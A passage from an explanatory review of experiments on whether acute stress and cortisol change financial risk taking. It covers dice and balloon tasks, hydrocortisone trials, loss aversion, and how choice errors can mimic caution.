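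A separate meta-analysis, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), found that acute stress impairs two abilities such comparisons require: working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. People who reason better also tend to do better in the dice game.

*Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* describes a more direct test with the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which people decide how much to bet at different odds. The only significant difference was that stressed participants adjusted their bets less to the odds. The researchers interpret this as greater risk taking. But adjusting too little means betting too much at poor odds and too little at good ones, which looks more like poor calculation than a liking for risk.

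Slower learning under stress would also look like risk taking in tasks such as the Iowa Gambling Task, where players have to discover which decks are bad.

However, the split between tasks does not rule out a stronger attraction to rewards. Tasks in which risky choices lose money on average often offer a large prize for those choices, as the dice game does with its €1,000 bets. A person whom stress has made more sensitive to large prizes would do badly in these tasks even if she could calculate as well as before.

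### The pull of rewards

Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall proposed such an account in *Risk and Reward Are Processed Differently in Decisions Made Under Stress*. They argue that stressed people more readily choose options that have rewarded them before and are worse at avoiding ones that turned out badly. They think the cause may be dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn from rewards.

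In the usual version of this account, stress raises dopamine activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. Cortisol may strengthen or prolong the increase. The person then gives more weight to a possible prize and less to a possible loss. They also become more inclined to repeat a choice after a win, and a loss discourages them less. Buckert and colleagues add that stress may also weaken the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people resist a tempting option.

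Stress might push people towards risk by making prizes more attractive or by distorting how they learn from results. Researchers can test these ideas separately by not telling people the results of their choices. People should still gamble more if stress makes prizes more attractive, but the effect should disappear if stress only distorts learning.

Evidence on the learning part is mixed. *Later stages of acute stress impair reinforcement-learning and feedback sensitivity* (Ben Hassen, Molins and colleagues, 2023) reports that people learn less well from feedback in the later stage of the stress response. This fits the account only in part, since they might learn less from wins as well as losses. *Acute stress selectively reduces reward sensitivity* contradicts the account more directly. Participants learned by trial and error which options usually paid off. In a later test, those who had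 reacted strongly to stress were worse at choosing the best option than at avoiding the worst one, while unstressed participants showed the opposite pattern. If stress makes people learn more from rewards, the stressed participants should have been especially good at choosing the best option.

A task that rewards risk-taking offers another test, because poor choices and a stronger attraction to rewards should push people in different directions. In *Stressed individuals exhibit pessimistic bursting beliefs and a lower risk preference*, Molins, Paz and colleagues (2022) used the balloon task with 94 participants, 78 of them women. Forty-six gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a virtual audience, and the rest watched a documentary. Each pump added €5 to the balloon's temporary winnings, and the balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th. A player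 who decides in advance when to stop earns the most on average by stopping after 64 pumps.

Molins and colleagues expected stress to make players take more risks. They used a statistical model to separate players' preference for risk from their beliefs about when the balloon would burst. But stressed players had a lower preference for risk and initially thought the balloon was more likely to burst. The researchers suggest that stress made them alert to danger, or that they had trouble learning from the results. Neither explanation supports the idea that stress generally draws people towards reward. Earlier balloon experiments had produced mixed results, and this one does not settle whether stress increases risk-taking.

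### Bolder choices without feedback

Buckert and colleagues tested whether stress changes risk taking when people cannot learn from their results. Participants chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble with a prize of 15, 20 or 30 points and a chance of one third, one half or two thirds. On average, the gamble paid more than the sure amount in a third of these choices, less in another third and the same in the rest. Other choices involved only losses, or a gamble that could bring a gain or a loss. The researchers paid participants according to randomly selected choices but showed no results until the end.

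The choices of the 55 stressed participants as a group did not differ significantly from those of the 20 controls. The researchers then separated the 26 cortisol responders, whose cortisol had risen by at least 2.5 nanomoles per litre, from the other 29. Responders took 54% of the gambles over gains, compared with 41% for the controls and 39% for the other stressed participants. The groups did not differ significantly in their choices over losses or in mixed gambles.

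Buckert and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that stress can increase risk taking without affecting learning. But that evidence depends on the cortisol responders, and the researchers acknowledge that these participants may already have been more willing to take risks. Only the comparison of all stressed participants with all controls is randomized. In that comparison, the stressed participants took about 46% of the gambles over gains, five percentage points more than the controls. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

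Poor calculation is hard to rule out. A person who chose entirely at random would take half the gambles, and with 26 responders, 54% is not distinguishable from 50%. Random choice would also make people less responsive to which option was worth more. Buckert and colleagues do not report this for gains, but it would be difficult to detect with only 18 such choices per person.

They also tested whether stress affects ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Participants chose between an even chance of 20 points and a gamble whose odds were partly or completely hidden. Responders chose the hidden odds 50% of the time, other stressed participants 49% and controls 48%. These similar rates suggest that stress did not make responders more comfortable with every kind of uncertainty. They took more risks only when the alternative was a sure gain.

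### Sure francs or a gamble for more

The largest of these experiments compared 173 stressed people with 179 controls. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, Bendahan, Goette and colleagues offered participants 10 Swiss francs for certain or a chance of winning 20. Each named the lowest probability of winning at which they would prefer the gamble. A person who is indifferent to risk names 50%, and a higher figure indicates risk aversion.

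A computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the participant's figure, the participant played the gamble at the odds drawn, and otherwise received the 10 francs. Participants therefore had a reason to answer honestly, because someone who named 80% but would have been happy with 60% might miss a gamble they wanted to play.

Unstressed people named about 65% on average. Those who answered right after the stressor named a significantly lower figure (p < 0.01), so they were less risk averse. Separate groups who answered about 20 and 45 minutes after the stressor began did not differ from the control group. Bendahan and colleagues describe a shift from boldness to caution over the hour, but their later results do not show that stressed people became more cautious than controls. They found no difference between men and women in the effect of stress.

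Participants with a larger cortisol response showed the effect more strongly. This does not establish that cortisol causes the effect, because the researchers classified people as responders by their total cortisol response across the session. For someone who chose early, part of that response came after the choice and could not have influenced it. A strong response may also simply indicate that the person found the session stressful.

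The three groups also differ less clearly in how recently they had been stressed than it first appears. The stressor had two parts, a mock job interview and mental arithmetic, and people in the latest group had recently gone through the second part when they chose. Bendahan and colleagues mention this as a limitation. If recent stress always makes people bolder, the arithmetic should have made this group bold again. It did not. People may have got used to the procedure, or the slower part of the stress response may have cancelled the effect.

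In a second game, the same choice also affected an anonymous stranger, who received 10 francs too if the participant took the sure amount and nothing if the participant gambled. A considerate person would therefore demand better odds before gambling. Stressed participants accepted worse odds than controls did (p < 0.01), and this difference did not change significantly over time.

Stressed people may have accepted lower odds because they were bolder or because they cared less about the stranger. The second explanation seems more likely at the later times, when stressed people were no bolder than controls with only their own money at stake. But cortisol did not predict behaviour in this game, and controls also paid little attention to the stranger at first. Controls demanded better odds only in the later groups, perhaps because the control procedure had left them slightly tense.

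### Caution right after stress

*Making decisions immediately post-stress* (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of this early boldness in 40 people tested in a brain scanner. Participants did mental arithmetic for about five minutes under a time limit that tightened as they got faster, while a bar on the screen showed them how badly they were doing. They then spent about five minutes making 84 choices between a sure gain and a gamble with the same expected value. Everyone also did an easier version of the arithmetic followed by the same choices, and half did this version first.

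Participants chose the gamble 37.1% of the time after the stressful arithmetic and 40.9% after the easier version (p = 0.028), a difference of about three choices in 84. The difference appeared whichever version came first, so practice does not explain it, though practice might explain the difference in Porcelli and Delgado's cold-water experiment.

The gambles offered a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning. Under the 1992 estimates for prospect theory, a typical person would refuse the 50% gamble but take the 10% one, because people give small probabilities too much weight. Mulay and colleagues report only the total for all three, so stress may have made people more averse to risk or just less attracted to long shots.

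The brain scans do not clarify the mechanism, because reduced prefrontal activity is compatible with either more or less gambling. Buckert and colleagues had suggested that weaker prefrontal control would make a tempting prize harder to resist, and so lead to more gambling. Mulay and colleagues found that after stress, participants had less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in controlled thinking, but gambled less. They suggest that stressed people chose the sure gain because it required less thought. Predicting the direction of the effect therefore requires an assumption about which option is easier or more tempting.

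The other evidence of early caution comes from the dice experiment mentioned earlier, in which caution gave way to risk taking. Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), in *Stress and decision making: A few minutes make all the difference*, divided 40 men into four groups of ten. Three groups went through the Trier Social Stress Test and played the original dice game 5, 18 or 28 minutes after the test began. The group tested at 5 minutes had prepared a speech but not yet given it. The control group rested with magazines for 18 minutes before playing.

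Only part of this pattern was statistically significant. Stressed men made fewer risky bets than the control group after 5 minutes (p = 0.044). The similar difference after 18 minutes just missed significance (p = 0.064), and the increase after 28 minutes was far from significant (p = 0.214). The clearest result was that the 28-minute group took more risks than either of the other stressed groups (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002).

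The researchers think that a moderate rise in noradrenaline and dopamine makes people alert and improves their decisions, and that cortisol later worsens them. This fits the dice game, where cautious bets are also better ones. But cortisol was already higher in the stressed groups than in the control group one minute after the stressor ended, when the 18-minute group was about to play, and that group still bet cautiously. For the explanation to work, cortisol would have to have its effect only at higher levels or after a delay.

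An earlier experiment provides some support for later risk taking in the same game. Starcke, Wolf and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Stress Influences Decision Making Under Explicit Risk Conditions*, compared 20 people who were expecting to give a speech with 20 who were not, and those expecting to speak made riskier bets. Pabst and colleagues say that these participants played near their cortisol peak. They give the effect as 0.96 standard deviations, almost four times the average that Starcke and Brand later found for tasks that punish risk. The 0.96 estimate was probably too high. An experiment with ten people per group would detect even an effect that large only about half the time.

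### Can timing reconcile the results?

The table compares the four experiments most relevant to timing. It gives times from the start of the stressor where the researchers report them. The times for Mulay and colleagues and for Buckert and colleagues are inferred from how long their procedures lasted.

| Experiment | Time of choices | Possible outcomes | Results shown after each choice? | Stressed people compared with controls |
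|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulay and colleagues | About 5 to 10 minutes | Gains | Yes | More cautious |
| Pabst and colleagues, dice game | 5 minutes | Gains and losses | Yes | More cautious |
| Pabst and colleagues, dice game | 18 minutes | Gains and losses | Yes | More cautious, not significant |
| Pabst and colleagues, dice game | 28 minutes | Gains and losses | Yes | Bolder, not significant |
| Bendahan and colleagues | Right after the stressor | Gains | No | Bolder |
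| Bendahan and colleagues | 20 and 45 minutes | Gains | No | No significant difference |
| Buckert and colleagues | About 30 to 45 minutes | Gains, losses or both | No | Bolder over gains, cortisol responders only |

Timing alone cannot reconcile these results. Soon after stress, people were more cautious in the experiment by Mulay and colleagues, who note that this agrees with the dice experiment. But people were bolder soon after stress in the much larger experiment by Bendahan and colleagues.

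Bendahan and colleagues think their results differ from those of the dice experiment mainly because the dice game mixes gains and losses, while their own gambles offered only gains. Mulay and colleagues' later result weakens this explanation, because their participants also chose only between gains and still became more cautious. However, the two stressors differed, and an interview before a panel may affect people differently from failing at arithmetic in a scanner.

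Feedback is another possible explanation. In both experiments with early caution, people saw the result of each choice before making the next one. Those who became bolder saw no results until later. Porcelli and Delgado, whose participants became more cautious over gains after cold water, also showed results. Stress might make people choose more safely after a disappointing result. This would be hard to reconcile with the idea that stressed people learn less from punishment. It also does not fit every experiment, since Pabst and colleagues showed results in the gain version of their dice game and found no effect of stress.

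Chance could account for much of the disagreement. The experiments in Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis had an average of 57 participants. Suppose that stress increases risk taking by 0.26 standard deviations, and that many experiments of about this size test the effect with two equal groups. Only about one in six would find a significant increase, and in another one in six the stressed group would be more cautious by chance. Researchers trying to explain these differences could easily attribute them to the timing, the task or the stressor.

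Differences in timing may still matter, and the contrast within the dice experiment is too large to dismiss. But Starcke and Brand found no significant effect of timing across the experiments they pooled. Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, which had far more people at each time than the dice experiment, suggests early boldness that fades, while the dice experiment suggests early caution followed by risk-taking. Researchers who use timing to explain the conflicting results have to choose between these sequences or explain why the order depends on the task.

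### When losses count for less

Stress could also increase gambling by making losses less painful. In *Logical decisions after a psychosocial stressor*, Molins, Hassen and colleagues (2023) gave 92 people either the Trier Social Stress Test or a video to watch, then offered them mixed gambles and estimated each person's loss aversion from their choices. About 30 minutes after the stressor began, stressed people were less loss averse than the others. The researchers had thought the later stage of stress might make losses stand out more.

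As a simplified example, suppose a person gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain and otherwise counts every dollar the same. She will accept a coin toss that could lose her $100 only if she could win more than $200. If stress reduces the weight to 1.5, she needs a possible win of only more than $150. Under stress, she would therefore accept a toss that wins $170 or loses $100, which she would refuse when calm.

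Loss aversion affects choices only in mixed gambles, where a person could either gain or lose. Lower loss aversion could therefore help explain why men made riskier bets in the original dice game 28 minutes after a stressor, but it cannot explain why Buckert's cortisol responders gambled more when they could only gain.

Accepting more mixed gambles also doesn't necessarily mean choosing badly. The coin toss in the example is worth $35 on average, so a person who cares only about average earnings should take it. For this reason, Molins and colleagues describe the stressed participants' decisions as more logical. But in the dice game, the bets with the largest possible losses are also the worst ones, so the same change would cost people money.

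Other studies of loss aversion do not show a consistent effect of timing. Molins, Ayuso and Serrano (2021), in *Emotional stress & decision-making*, also expected an increase in loss aversion but found a decrease, in an experiment with 69 people, some of whom had watched a distressing five-minute video. *Early stages of the acute physical stress response increase loss aversion* instead reports an increase soon after physical exercise, in people playing the Iowa Gambling Task. Exercise may differ from other stressors, and estimates of loss aversion from that task also depend on how players learn about the decks.

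Buckert and colleagues' mixed gambles provide a more direct check, because participants knew the odds and chose about as long after the stressor as in the 2023 experiment. Lower loss aversion should have made them accept more of these gambles, but they did not accept significantly more, even when their cortisol had risen sharply.

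## The view that raised cortisol makes people cautious

Giving a speech to a panel raises cortisol, but it also raises heart rate, releases noradrenaline and makes people nervous, and any of these could change their choices. Comparing people whose cortisol rose with those whose cortisol didn't fails to isolate the hormone's effect, because the two groups may already have differed before the speech. Some researchers therefore leave out the stressor and give people pills of hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol. They can then choose the dose and randomly assign people to take the drug or a placebo.

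The view that raised cortisol makes people cautious rests mainly on one experiment that kept cortisol high for eight days, much longer than acute stress lasts. Single doses of cortisol, which resemble acute stress more closely, made people more cautious in one experiment and less cautious in several, and had no effect in others.

### Cortisol on a trading floor

The eight-day experiment grew out of research on professional traders. Coates and Herbert (2008), in *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor*, measured the hormones of male traders at work. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*, 17 traders gave saliva samples at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. on eight consecutive business days. They also recorded their profit or loss each time. A trader's cortisol rose when his results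 varied more and when the market became more volatile.

Coates and Herbert had hoped to study traders when the market was most turbulent, but National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* notes that the period was unusually stable. Volatility rose during the eight days, but from a low level, so the measurements may not show how traders' hormones behave in a crisis.

They also can't show whether cortisol changes how much risk a trader takes. Uncertainty might raise cortisol and separately make traders change their strategy. Herbert (2018), in *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, explains that the most direct test would be to give hormones to people while they trade for a living, which is legally, practically and ethically impossible. Researchers can give hormones to volunteers in a laboratory, but volunteers there seldom have much to win or lose.

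### Eight days on hydrocortisone

The traders' average daily cortisol had risen by 68% over the eight days. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues set out to produce the same rise in 36 volunteers, 20 men and 16 women. They expected a brief rise to leave risk taking unchanged or increase it slightly, and a long one to reduce it.

Twenty-eight of the volunteers took hydrocortisone for one eight-day period and a placebo for another, with a break in between. Half started with the placebo. The remaining eight took a placebo both times so that the researchers could see whether practice alone changed people's choices. They found no sign that it did. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking what.

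The researchers calculated each dose from body weight, using a method designed for patients whose adrenal glands no longer work. Volunteers took their capsules at 7 a.m., 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. Cortisol normally falls during the day, and the later doses kept it raised, as in people under chronic stress.

At the start and end of each period, the volunteers made 45 choices between pairs of lotteries with known odds. In one pair, the safer lottery offered a high chance of £30 and a low chance of £90. The riskier one offered a better chance of £90 but some chance of nothing. Afterwards, the researchers picked one choice at random and paid out the result.

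Ninety minutes after the first dose, cortisol in saliva was 235% higher than on placebo, but the volunteers' attitude to risk had not changed significantly (p = 0.328). After a week in which cortisol averaged 69% above the placebo level, they had become more risk averse (p = 0.022), choosing lotteries with lower average payouts and less variable prizes.

Kandasamy and colleagues illustrate the size of the change with a coin toss that pays £100 for heads and nothing for tails. Their figures fit a formula in which the value of x pounds is x^r, and a lower r means each further pound adds less value. They estimated r at 0.50 on placebo and 0.35 after a week on hydrocortisone.

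On placebo, £100 has a value of 100^0.50, or 10. An even chance of winning it is worth 5, and the sure amount with that value is £25. On hydrocortisone, £100 has a value of about 5.0, an even chance of winning it is worth 2.5, and the sure amount with that value is £14. The risk premium, which is the average return a person would give up to avoid the gamble, rose from £25 to £36.

The estimate is imprecise. Assuming the placebo figure of £25 is exact, the p-value implies that the sure amount on hydrocortisone could plausibly lie between about £4 and £23. The true effect may therefore be very large or barely noticeable.

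The design makes cortisol a likely cause of any change in risk preferences. Heart rate did not differ between the hydrocortisone and placebo periods, nor did testosterone in men or estradiol in women. A within-person analysis also found that participants were more risk averse when their cortisol was higher (p = 0.002). But much of the variation in cortisol presumably came from the pills, so this result may largely duplicate the main one.

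### What a week of cortisol did to the weighing of chances

People may turn down a gamble because they care little about the larger prize or because they give its probability too little weight. Kandasamy and colleagues estimated the two separately. After a week on hydrocortisone, men's probability weighting had become more distorted (p = 0.028), while women's had not changed significantly. Compared with women, men gave small probabilities more weight and large ones less. After allowing for these distortions, the researchers still found an increase in risk aversion in men and women combined (p = 0.023).

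In men, the two changes can have opposite effects on the appeal of a small chance of a large prize. The extra weight on small probabilities makes the gamble more attractive, while the lower value of large prizes makes it less so. When the gain is likely, both changes make the sure amount more attractive by comparison. A man on hydrocortisone might therefore turn down a 90% chance of £60 more readily than before and still be tempted by a 5% chance of £90.

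The lotteries in Kandasamy and colleagues' study paid either money or nothing, so the results concern only gains. If the same distortion occurred with losses, men would have more reason to avoid gambles with an unlikely loss, which would seem more threatening, and to take gambles with a likely loss, which would seem less certain. Nobody has shown that a week of raised cortisol has this effect on choices about losses.

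The researchers suggest that a long rise in cortisol could make people cautious in two ways. In the amygdala, it can promote anxiety, so that people see threats where there are none. In the prefrontal cortex, it can make attention less flexible, so that people stick to what they know instead of searching for better options. The researchers did not measure either process, and much of the evidence comes from animals or from longer periods of stress.

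The endocrinologist Mark Gurnell, who co-authored the experiment, thinks this response can turn a falling market into a crash, because volatility raises traders' cortisol and makes them avoid risk just when the market needs buyers. His account requires the uncertainty to last for days or weeks.

### One large dose and riskier shares

Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* that cortisol made people take more risks. Herbert worked on this study, while Coates had helped run the eight-day experiment, so the two researchers who wrote the trader study together later published opposite results.

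Cueva and colleagues gave young men a single 100 mg dose of hydrocortisone in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart. The men started trading an hour after taking the capsule. Of the 34 participants, four did not return for the second session. The researchers also excluded a man who had earned eight to nine times as much as the others in one session and later admitted to being an experienced gambler, leaving 29 men.

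Each man started with £10 and invested in two imaginary shares over 80 rounds. He could also bet on a price falling. He saw a graph of past prices and had five seconds for each decision. Each share was either volatile, with wide price swings, or calm, and could switch between these states every ten rounds. Nobody told the men about these states.

The men invested 70% more in volatile shares on hydrocortisone than on placebo (p = 0.030). Neither their investment in less volatile shares nor their total investment changed significantly. Cortisol therefore seems to have affected their choice of shares more than the total they invested.

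Because the men played twice, practice could also have affected their choices. Those who took the placebo first invested 177% more in volatile shares in the second week, while those who took hydrocortisone first invested 13% less. A 55% increase from playing a second time and a 78% increase from hydrocortisone would produce roughly these figures. Cueva and colleagues' test, which compares the changes in the two groups, also supports an effect of the drug (p = 0.018).

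They conclude that cortisol directly increased the men's willingness to take risks. Cortisol did not significantly change their predictions of future prices, their confidence or their profits. But the volatile shares also rose faster on average than the less volatile ones, so investing more in them could reflect a stronger interest in high returns instead of greater tolerance of risk. The shares were also mixed gambles, because they could gain or lose money. A man who minds losses less would invest more in volatile shares even if his attitude to gains stayed the same.

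A second part of the work supports the result more weakly. Cueva and colleagues had 142 men and women trade shares with one another in groups of about ten. Each share would eventually pay about £1, so there was little reason to trade it at any other price. Men with higher cortisol before the session traded more in the first round. Among groups that included men, those with higher average cortisol traded at prices further from the true one. No one received a hormone in this part, so excitement about trading may have both raised men's cortisol and led them to trade more.

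Other drug experiments offer little support for the dopamine account, which suggests that cortisol might make people bolder by making rewards more attractive. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three experiments in which people took 20, 30 or 40 mg of hydrocortisone and then worked or learned for rewards. The drug had no significant effect on performance in any of the three. Cueva and colleagues also mention evidence that cortisol reduces the striatum's response to rewards, whereas the dopamine account predicts an increase.

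### Does duration explain the contradiction?

Cueva and colleagues think that cortisol's effect on risk-taking may depend on how long it stays raised. A single dose produces a short peak, while repeated doses keep cortisol high and remove its normal daily rhythm. The researchers link the short peak to reduced attention to threats, which would make risks less off-putting, and the longer rise to greater risk aversion.

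This explanation is biologically plausible because cortisol can affect the brain over different timescales. According to Herbert, it can act within minutes through receptors on the surface of nerve cells. It can also enter the cells and switch genes on or off, which takes longer and can affect the cells for hours or days. Kandasamy and colleagues also predicted before their experiment that only the long rise would make people cautious, so the explanation was not invented merely to reconcile the two results.

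Their first-day result also suggests that the amount of cortisol doesn't determine how cautious people become. A rise of 235% had no detectable effect after 90 minutes, while a rise of 69% made people more cautious after a week. However, the researchers compare each day with placebo and do not report comparing the two days directly, so the effects may not really differ.

Duration also leaves half of the contradiction unexplained. Kandasamy's volunteers had also taken just a single dose on their first day, but they did not become noticeably bolder. Perhaps their dose was too low, since Cueva and colleagues describe 100 mg as in the upper range of what researchers use. Differences in the samples and tasks could also matter. Only one sample included women, and only one task had unknown odds and possible losses. Or Kandasamy's experiment, with 36 people, may have missed a modest increase in risk-taking.

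A further result suggests that even a short rise in cortisol can make people cautious. In a 2020 experiment by Metz and colleagues, men chose fewer gambles with only possible gains 45 minutes after taking 10 mg of hydrocortisone (p < 0.01, as reported by Sarmiento and colleagues). They did not become significantly more cautious when they could also lose money. This is the best evidence for an effect of a short rise, and like the eight-day result, it concerns gains.

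To find out whether duration matters, researchers could randomly assign people to one dose or a week of doses and give everyone the same lotteries, some with gains and some with losses. They would also need to test single doses of different sizes.

### Cortisol together with noradrenaline

A stressor raises noradrenaline as well as cortisol, and the two may together have effects that neither has alone. To test this, researchers combine hydrocortisone with yohimbine, a drug that increases the release of noradrenaline. Yohimbine also affects serotonin and dopamine, so it is a less exact tool than hydrocortisone.

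According to Sarmiento and colleagues, Margittai and colleagues gave 92 men either 20 mg of hydrocortisone, 20 mg of yohimbine, both drugs or a placebo in a 2018 study. After 45 minutes, the men chose between sure amounts and gambles that could win or lose money. A computer selected each new choice based on the man's earlier answers, to estimate his loss aversion and risk aversion as precisely as possible.

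Men who had taken both drugs were less loss averse than the others. Neither drug reduced loss aversion by itself, and no combination changed risk aversion. The drugs also did not make the men's choices less consistent, so the lower loss aversion does not appear to result from careless answers. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) likewise found that neither cortisol nor noradrenaline affected consistency in a task where people divided money between themselves and others.

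The result fits an experiment described earlier, in which Molins and colleagues found lower loss aversion about half an hour after a social stressor. It also suggests that studies of hydrocortisone alone could miss an effect of stress.

Metz and colleagues used the same four-group design with 104 men but gave only 10 mg of each drug. They found no change in loss aversion from either drug alone or from both together. Sarmiento and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to dose and suggest that loss aversion may fall only when stress is very strong. That is possible, but each dose has been tested only once in this design. With about 25 men in each group, chance could also have produced an effect in the first experiment or hidden one in the second.

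The results for risk aversion are harder to explain by dose. The men became more cautious over gains after 10 mg of hydrocortisone but not after 20 mg. If cortisol simply made people cautious, the higher dose should have had at least as strong an effect.

Low and high doses could conceivably work in different ways, because cortisol binds to two kinds of receptor. Mineralocorticoid receptors bind it about ten times more readily and are largely occupied even at rest, while glucocorticoid receptors fill up mainly when levels are high. A low dose might therefore make people cautious through mineralocorticoid receptors, and a higher dose might cancel that effect through glucocorticoid receptors. But in an experiment by Deuter and colleagues, people who took fludrocortisone, which acts mainly on mineralocorticoid receptors, took more risks in the balloon task.

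Propranolol blocks some of noradrenaline's effects. Rogers and colleagues found that 80 mg made people distinguish less between large and small possible losses when they were likely to lose. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found that the same dose had no overall effect on loss aversion, though loss aversion fell in people who had received more of the drug. If noradrenaline and cortisol together make losses count for less, blocking noradrenaline probably shouldn't do the same.

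Noradrenaline by itself seems to have little effect on risk taking. Sarmiento and colleagues found no effect of yohimbine alone in three experiments, or of reboxetine in a fourth. Both drugs increase noradrenaline. This weakens Pabst and colleagues' suggestion that a moderate rise in noradrenaline helps explain why people made more cautious bets soon after a stressor.

### Dose and delay

Sarmiento and colleagues found 16 experiments on decision-making in healthy adults. They considered these too varied to combine in a meta-analysis, so they based their conclusions on a comparison of individual results. They suggest that the delay between taking the pill and starting the task explains why drugs that imitate cortisol sometimes increase risk taking. The increases appeared after delays of 60 minutes or more, about when cortisol's slower effects on genes begin.

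The table shows the experiments they compare and two they do not include, one by Kandasamy and colleagues and one by Fricke, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task*. It also shows experiments by Robertson and colleagues, Kluen and colleagues, and Putman and colleagues, which used the balloon task or gambles for money. Participant numbers include those who took a placebo or yohimbine. The drug was hydrocortisone except where noted.

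| Experiment | Dose | Delay before choices | Participants | Effect on risk taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | 10 mg | 45 minutes | 104 men | Less over gains, no significant change in mixed gambles |
| Margittai and colleagues | 20 mg | 45 minutes | 92 men | No significant change |
| Fricke and colleagues | 20 mg | 45 minutes | 94 men and women | No clear change |
| Robertson and colleagues | 50 mg of cortisone | 60 minutes | About 10 men | No significant change |
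| Cueva and colleagues | 100 mg | 60 minutes | 29 men | More, in volatile shares |
| Kluen and colleagues | 20 mg | 85 minutes | 103 men and women | More, in men only |
| Kandasamy and colleagues, first day | By body weight | 90 minutes | 36 men and women | No significant change |
| Putman and colleagues | 40 mg | 120 minutes | 29 men | More |
| Deuter and colleagues | 0.4 mg of fludrocortisone | 150 minutes | 80 men and women | More |
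| Kandasamy and colleagues, after a week | By body weight, three times a day | About a week | 36 men and women | Less |

Four of the nine single-dose experiments found more risk taking, all with a delay of at least 60 minutes between dose and choice. This pattern could be due to chance. If delay made no difference, all four increases would fall among the six experiments with longer delays about 12% of the time. Kandasamy's first-day result also goes against the pattern, because the volunteers chose 90 minutes after their dose, when slow effects should have begun, and took no more risk than on placebo.

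Dose could explain the results about as well as delay. Participants became bolder after 100 mg of hydrocortisone in Cueva's experiment and 40 mg in Putman's, but not after 20 mg in Margittai's and Fricke's. Kluen's experiment is the exception, because 20 mg made the men bolder. Delay is also hard to separate from the amount of cortisol in the body. Hydrocortisone peaks about an hour after people swallow it, so participants tested after 45 minutes may have had less cortisol as well as less time for it to act.

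Fricke and colleagues provide the most recent evidence. They gave 48 men and 48 women hydrocortisone, yohimbine, both or a placebo, and later excluded two men who had not followed instructions. Participants played the balloon task before taking the capsules and again 45 minutes later, so the researchers could compare each person's play with their own starting level, which makes a drug effect easier to detect. Each session had 60 balloons in three colours. The players were not told that the colours indicated how soon a balloon was likely to burst.

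The researchers expected the two drugs together to increase risk taking, as stress does on average in Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis. The drugs raised cortisol, blood pressure and the salivary marker of noradrenaline, but did not clearly change how people played. Participants were slightly more cautious in the second session whatever they had taken, stopping after 11.7 clicks on average, down from 12.5. One interaction between both drugs, sex and session was significant for the share of burst balloons, but follow-up tests did not explain it. Bayes factors favoured models without any drug effect on that share by at least 15 to 1, though some were inconclusive for the number of clicks.

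The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect of 20 mg after 45 minutes, but not against a small one. The researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, but the average effect of stress in Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis was smaller. Familiarity with the task may also have hidden an effect. Fricke and colleagues cite an experiment in which stress made women more cautious in the balloon task only on the day they first played it.

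They also failed to repeat Kluen's finding of riskier play in men, although they used the same version of the task and the same dose. Kluen's participants waited 85 minutes, so the proposed delay could explain the difference. But a null result after 45 minutes would be equally expected if hydrocortisone had no effect. Testing the idea requires giving people the same dose and randomly assigning them to play after different delays.

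Even if researchers confirm that pills take time to affect risk taking, the same might not be true of stress. Starcke and Brand included only experiments in which people made their choices within an hour of the stressor, and still found a small increase in risk taking. Bendahan and colleagues, in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, found that people took more risks soon after a stressor but not later, the reverse of what Sarmiento and colleagues propose for pills. People who take hydrocortisone usually don't feel stressed, and Fricke's participants could not tell whether they had taken an active drug. If people choose differently only when fear or embarrassment accompanies the hormones, a pill won't produce that effect, whatever the timing.

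## The view that acute stress leaves risk preferences unchanged

Some researchers conclude that acute stress does not change people's attitude to risk. They give two main reasons why so many experiments found that it does. Most of the experiments were small, so chance could easily produce a difference between the groups. Most researchers also measured risk taking by the share of gambles that people chose, which depends on more than attitude to risk.

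Counting the gambles people take mixes their attitude to risk with their loss aversion and the consistency of their choices. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues compare this to keeping people under stress while they both learn a list and take a memory test on it. A poor score would not show whether stress had harmed their learning or their recall.

### How mistakes can look like caution

Parslow and Rose explain why random mistakes don't cancel out over many choices, using two imaginary people with identical tastes, one of whom makes mistakes. Numbers for this example can come from their own task, which consists of 20 choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss. The riskier toss pays more on average in 13 of them.

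Suppose Anna and Ben both care only about the average payout. Anna never makes a mistake, so she takes the safer toss in seven of the 20 choices. Ben picks the wrong toss in one choice out of ten. On average, he wrongly rejects the safer toss in 0.7 of those seven choices and wrongly takes it in 1.3 of the other 13. He therefore averages 7.6 safe choices, and a researcher who counts them will think he is slightly more risk averse than Anna.

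Among cautious people, the same error rate has the opposite effect. If Anna and Ben both preferred the safer toss in 14 of the 20 choices, Anna would take it 14 times and Ben 13.2 times on average, so Ben would seem bolder. Mistakes pull the count towards ten, because someone who chose at random would take each toss half the time. So if stress makes people careless, it could make them seem more cautious in one experiment and bolder in another.

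Excluding error-prone people from the analysis does not solve the problem. Parslow and Rose note that these people tend to do worse on reasoning tests and may also differ in their attitude to risk. If stress causes mistakes, excluding people who make them would remove more people from the stressed group than from the control group, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

### Two days of gambles

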